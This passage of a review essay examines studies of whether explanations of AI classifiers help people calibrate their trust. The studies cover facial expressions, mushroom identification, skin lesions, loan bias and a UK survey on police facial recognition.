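| Hints triggered | 0.66 | 2.76 |
| Collisions | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The players who got explanations accepted more of the hints, and the trust they reported was about 1.3 standard deviations higher. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average player with an explanation trusted the system more than about 90% of the players without one. With ten people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller.

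Both groups used the same software, so the extra trust did not come from better accuracy. The players with explanations knew which faces to pull and could get a hint when they needed one. Their extra trust may have been reasonable, since the system was more useful to them, but the study did not test whether they trusted it less when it misread their faces.

Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) did test wrong readings in a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*. They showed 280 people 28 photographs of faces, half of which a classifier had misread. Without seeing the classifier's answers, participants said which emotion they saw and which one they thought the classifier would report. The researchers counted trust as appropriate if a participant's two answers matched on a photograph the classifier got right, or differed on one it got wrong. Someone who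 always expected the classifier to agree with them would have scored 50%.

Three groups saw explanations based on facial movements: one as words ("nose wrinkled"), one as outlines on the face, and one as both. All three showed significantly more appropriate trust than a group without explanations. LIME, SHAP and gradient heatmaps did not significantly improve it. On a trust questionnaire at the end, none of the groups differed significantly, so researchers who had used only the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

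The result is encouraging, but it may not mean that people understood the classifier's reasons. A second network produced the list of facial movements, and one of its inputs was the classifier's prediction. The list could have revealed that hidden prediction without describing how the classifier reached it. The scoring was also lenient. If the classifier misread a sad face as fearful, a participant who answered "anger" and expected "disgust" from the classifier would have counted as trusting it appropriately.

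### Picking mushrooms with an app

Misplaced trust in a mushroom app can be fatal, because some edible species closely resemble poisonous ones. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments with an invented app, in which people decided whether mushrooms were edible and whether to pick them. The app used a version of ResNet-50 that was sometimes wrong. It showed everyone the most likely species, with a percentage for each and whether it was edible. In the first two experiments, some people also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and, for each suggested species, the most similar training photograph.

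In the first experiment, with 410 online participants, these explanations led to significantly more correct decisions, but a general lesson about how the AI worked had no significant effect. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, repeated the comparison with 328 visitors to an Austrian arts festival, who searched for model mushrooms in an artificial forest. People with explanations again made better decisions. The explanations had affected trust in the online experiment, but at the festival they had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the app.

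The festival visitors made better use of the app without reporting significantly more or less trust in it, so studies need to measure reported trust and reliance separately.

In the third experiment, from *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues gave each of 501 people either no explanation or one kind of explanation. Showing people similar photographs improved their decisions the most, while Grad-CAM helped less than its popularity would suggest. The explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong prediction or believe a right one. For example, a heatmap that highlighted only the background of a mushroom photograph could warn people that something was wrong. But explanations do not reliably give such warnings. In HIVE, people found many explanations of wrong predictions convincing.

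These are some of the best results for explanations shown to non-experts, partly because each experiment included people who saw only the predictions. But they don't prove that anyone understood the network. Someone who compares a mushroom with a photograph of a death cap may notice the resemblance, whatever the network based its prediction on. If so, the results would still be a good reason to put photographs in a mushroom app, but they would be weaker evidence that explaining a classifier helps people judge how much to trust it.

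### Showing how certain a model is

An app can also display the model's confidence in each prediction. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that this helped people judge when to trust the model, while explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that covers a whole collection of images. The method, Unsupervised DeepView, draws a map with a dot for every image and marks where the model is uncertain or easy to fool. Sample images beside the map are labelled "certain" or "uncertain". The 196 participants imagined they were choosing software to read handwritten digits for a company, and rated models from 1 to 6, with lower numbers meaning more trust.

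| Comparison | More trustworthy model | Less trustworthy model | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures only (196 people) | 2.37 | 2.95 | 0.70 |
| DeepView map and samples (100 people) | 2.91 | 3.51 | 0.52 |

In the first comparison, one model scored 95% on one test and 90% on a second, while the other scored 99% and 80%, a sign that it might have memorised examples. People who saw only these percentages mostly trusted the first model, which was the right choice. In the second comparison, both models had the same accuracy, but one was uncertain about far fewer images, and those images did look badly written. People trusted that model more, as the researchers had hoped.

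However, people could have picked the better model for a bad reason. Of the 85 who explained their choice, 36 had looked at how many dots were certain or uncertain, and 29 had checked whether the labels suited the sample images. The first approach would also favour a model that is certain about everything, including its mistakes. The study would have needed to include an overconfident model to test whether people's trust was calibrated or they just preferred confident models. People were not significantly more satisfied with the map than with the percentages, and some found its background colours confusing.

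Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared trust with accuracy case by case. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK each judged 15 predictions about skin lesions. Every photograph came with a melanoma score, an Integrated Gradients heatmap and a reliability score, which was low for images unlike the model's training images. These three signals could conflict. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a heatmap that mostly agreed with an expert's outline, but a reliability score of only 11.

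Before they started, some participants saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's answer, even though the lesion was the same. The researchers then measured calibration, or how closely each person's ratings matched the model's actual performance. Only this warning reliably changed calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases, not for trust in the system as a whole.

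Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses during the task, so they had little to learn from. They also found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, which suggests that a "trust" rating may often be a guess about accuracy.

### Understanding a biased model

If a model is unfair, people who understand it should trust it less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model used a table of data rather than images. It recommended whether to give someone a loan based on their age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was more likely to recommend loans for men, so "bias" here means a difference in who gets a loan rather than in error rates.

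Each participant saw seven loan recommendations, all explained with the same type of chart. Two of the applicants were identical except for sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them. The researchers tested how well participants understood the model, then asked how biased they thought it was and how much they trusted it. The table shows average scores for the 438 participants who saw one of the six existing types of chart. Higher scores mean more understanding, perceived bias or trust.

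| Chart | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, stacked bars | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a coloured table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| One graph per factor | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors, if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw the two charts they understood least. Individuals who understood the charts better also tended to trust the model less, but the correlation was only −0.28, so differences in understanding accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. Perceived bias seems to explain this link, because understanding no longer had a significant relationship with trust once the researchers controlled for it.

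Making the model fairer without changing the chart's design raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the chart so that people noticed less bias, without changing the model, also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, even though people still understood the chart well. A company that measured only trust would count both changes as improvements, although the second left the model as unfair as before.

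The same pattern would appear with image classifiers only if the explanation were faithful and identified the unfair factor. Heatmaps, unlike the loan charts, have no entry labelled "sex". Viewers would also need a comparison like the one between the two applicants who differed only in sex. With photographs, that would mean changing a person's apparent sex and nothing else, which image generators struggle to do. And the unfairness would have to be visible in individual predictions, which a difference in error rates usually isn't.

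The wolf classifier met most of these conditions, and students trusted it less after they saw LIME explanations. Anyone who judged LIME by how much it raised trust would have counted this drop as a failure.

Raising trust is still a reasonable goal for explanations of some systems. A patient who dismisses a reliable warning about a skin lesion may come to as much harm as one who believes a false reassurance. Whether an explanation should raise or lower trust depends on how good the system is and how much people already trust it. Designers can test a type of explanation by showing it to people for both a sound model and a flawed one. If trust rises equally for both, the explanations are raising trust without helping people judge which model deserves it.

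### What people look at besides the explanation

People also judge a system by things other than explanations of its predictions. Most participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what non-experts want from explainable AI, said they needed to know how accurate a system was before they could trust it. One said that even if an AI explained a medical decision, they couldn't judge it without professional knowledge. Some asked about the size of the training dataset, which they saw as the AI's experience. Others looked for peer review, endorsements or a company with a good reputation.

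These are sensible questions for someone who can't check the predictions, but the answers can mislead. A large dataset can still contain a shortcut, as the chest X-rays with hospital markings did, and a respected company can sell a poor product. People's own experience with a system also strongly influences their trust. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust more than the accuracy they had been told.

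People's willingness to use a classifier also depends on the stakes. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of the bird app Merlin about both explanations and trust. The users considered the app trustworthy and said they trusted it, but they often checked an identification before accepting it. The researchers also asked whether they would use Merlin to help a vet identify a sick bird, or on a game show where they could win or lose money. In some of these high-stakes situations, users decided against it.

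Merlin's users showed something close to calibrated trust. They trusted the app in general, but checked individual answers and were more careful when a mistake would matter more. Their knowledge of birds was important for this. People who can't check a prediction, such as patients or suspects, have to depend much more on whoever runs the system.

### Public support for police face matching

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales. Of these, 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it. Support varied greatly with trust in the police.

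| Trust in the police | Support police facial recognition |
|---|---|
| Completely | 81% |
| Somewhat | 72% |
| Not very much | 46% |
| Not at all | 30% |

The survey can't show that trust in the police causes support, since other differences between these groups might explain it. But few people seem to have based their opinion on how the software works, since only 25% had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition.

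Much of the support was also conditional. Nearly everyone (97%) thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to search their database for a suspect's face after a crime, but only 36% thought it always acceptable. While 81% accepted the use of live cameras that scan passers-by at airports, 37% accepted it on residential streets. People were more accepting when the crime was serious. These are opinions about when and where police should use the technology, and an explanation of a match wouldn't address them.

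When the Home Office gave people a list of possible concerns, 68% chose misuse or hacking, 49% chose false identification of suspects, and 46% chose a lack of control over what data the police collect. Only 20% chose bias and 19% poor accuracy or reliability. It is odd that so many more people chose false identification than poor accuracy, because false identifications are a kind of inaccuracy. People may respond more strongly to the idea of a wrong suspect than to an abstract word like "reliable".

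People worried mainly about security, accuracy and control over data. The published findings don't include the remedies they want, so it's unclear how many would ask for an explanation, independent oversight or a way to contest a match. On medical AI, the citizens' juries mostly chose accuracy over an explanation, while the Augsburg focus group asked for openness about the use of AI and a right to refuse it.

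The timing of the police survey is a bigger problem. When people answered it in January 2025, police chiefs already knew about the software's bias, but the public would not learn of it for almost a year. Respondents who supported the technology did so without that information. Black respondents were significantly more likely than others to oppose the technology, even though the results that might have justified their doubts were still unpublished.

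The government called the survey encouraging in the foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, and said the public seemed to support police use "with the necessary safeguards". The survey is reasonable evidence that most people like the idea of catching criminals this way, but poor evidence that they would accept software with the error rates the National Physical Laboratory found.

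Police and crime commissioners, who oversee police forces on the public's behalf, responded the day after the survey came out. Their association, the APCC (2025), objected that communities affected by the failures had not heard about them. It said public trust would require full transparency, independent testing before police use a system, continuing oversight, and accountability when things go wrong, but it did not ask for explanations of individual matches.

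Publishing the error rates may well have reduced public support for the police. If people responded by trusting the old software less, particularly for searches involving Black women, their trust better matched its accuracy. The police could then try to regain that trust by fixing the software or raising the threshold. A more reassuring explanation of each match might restore trust sooner, but it wouldn't prevent wrong matches.
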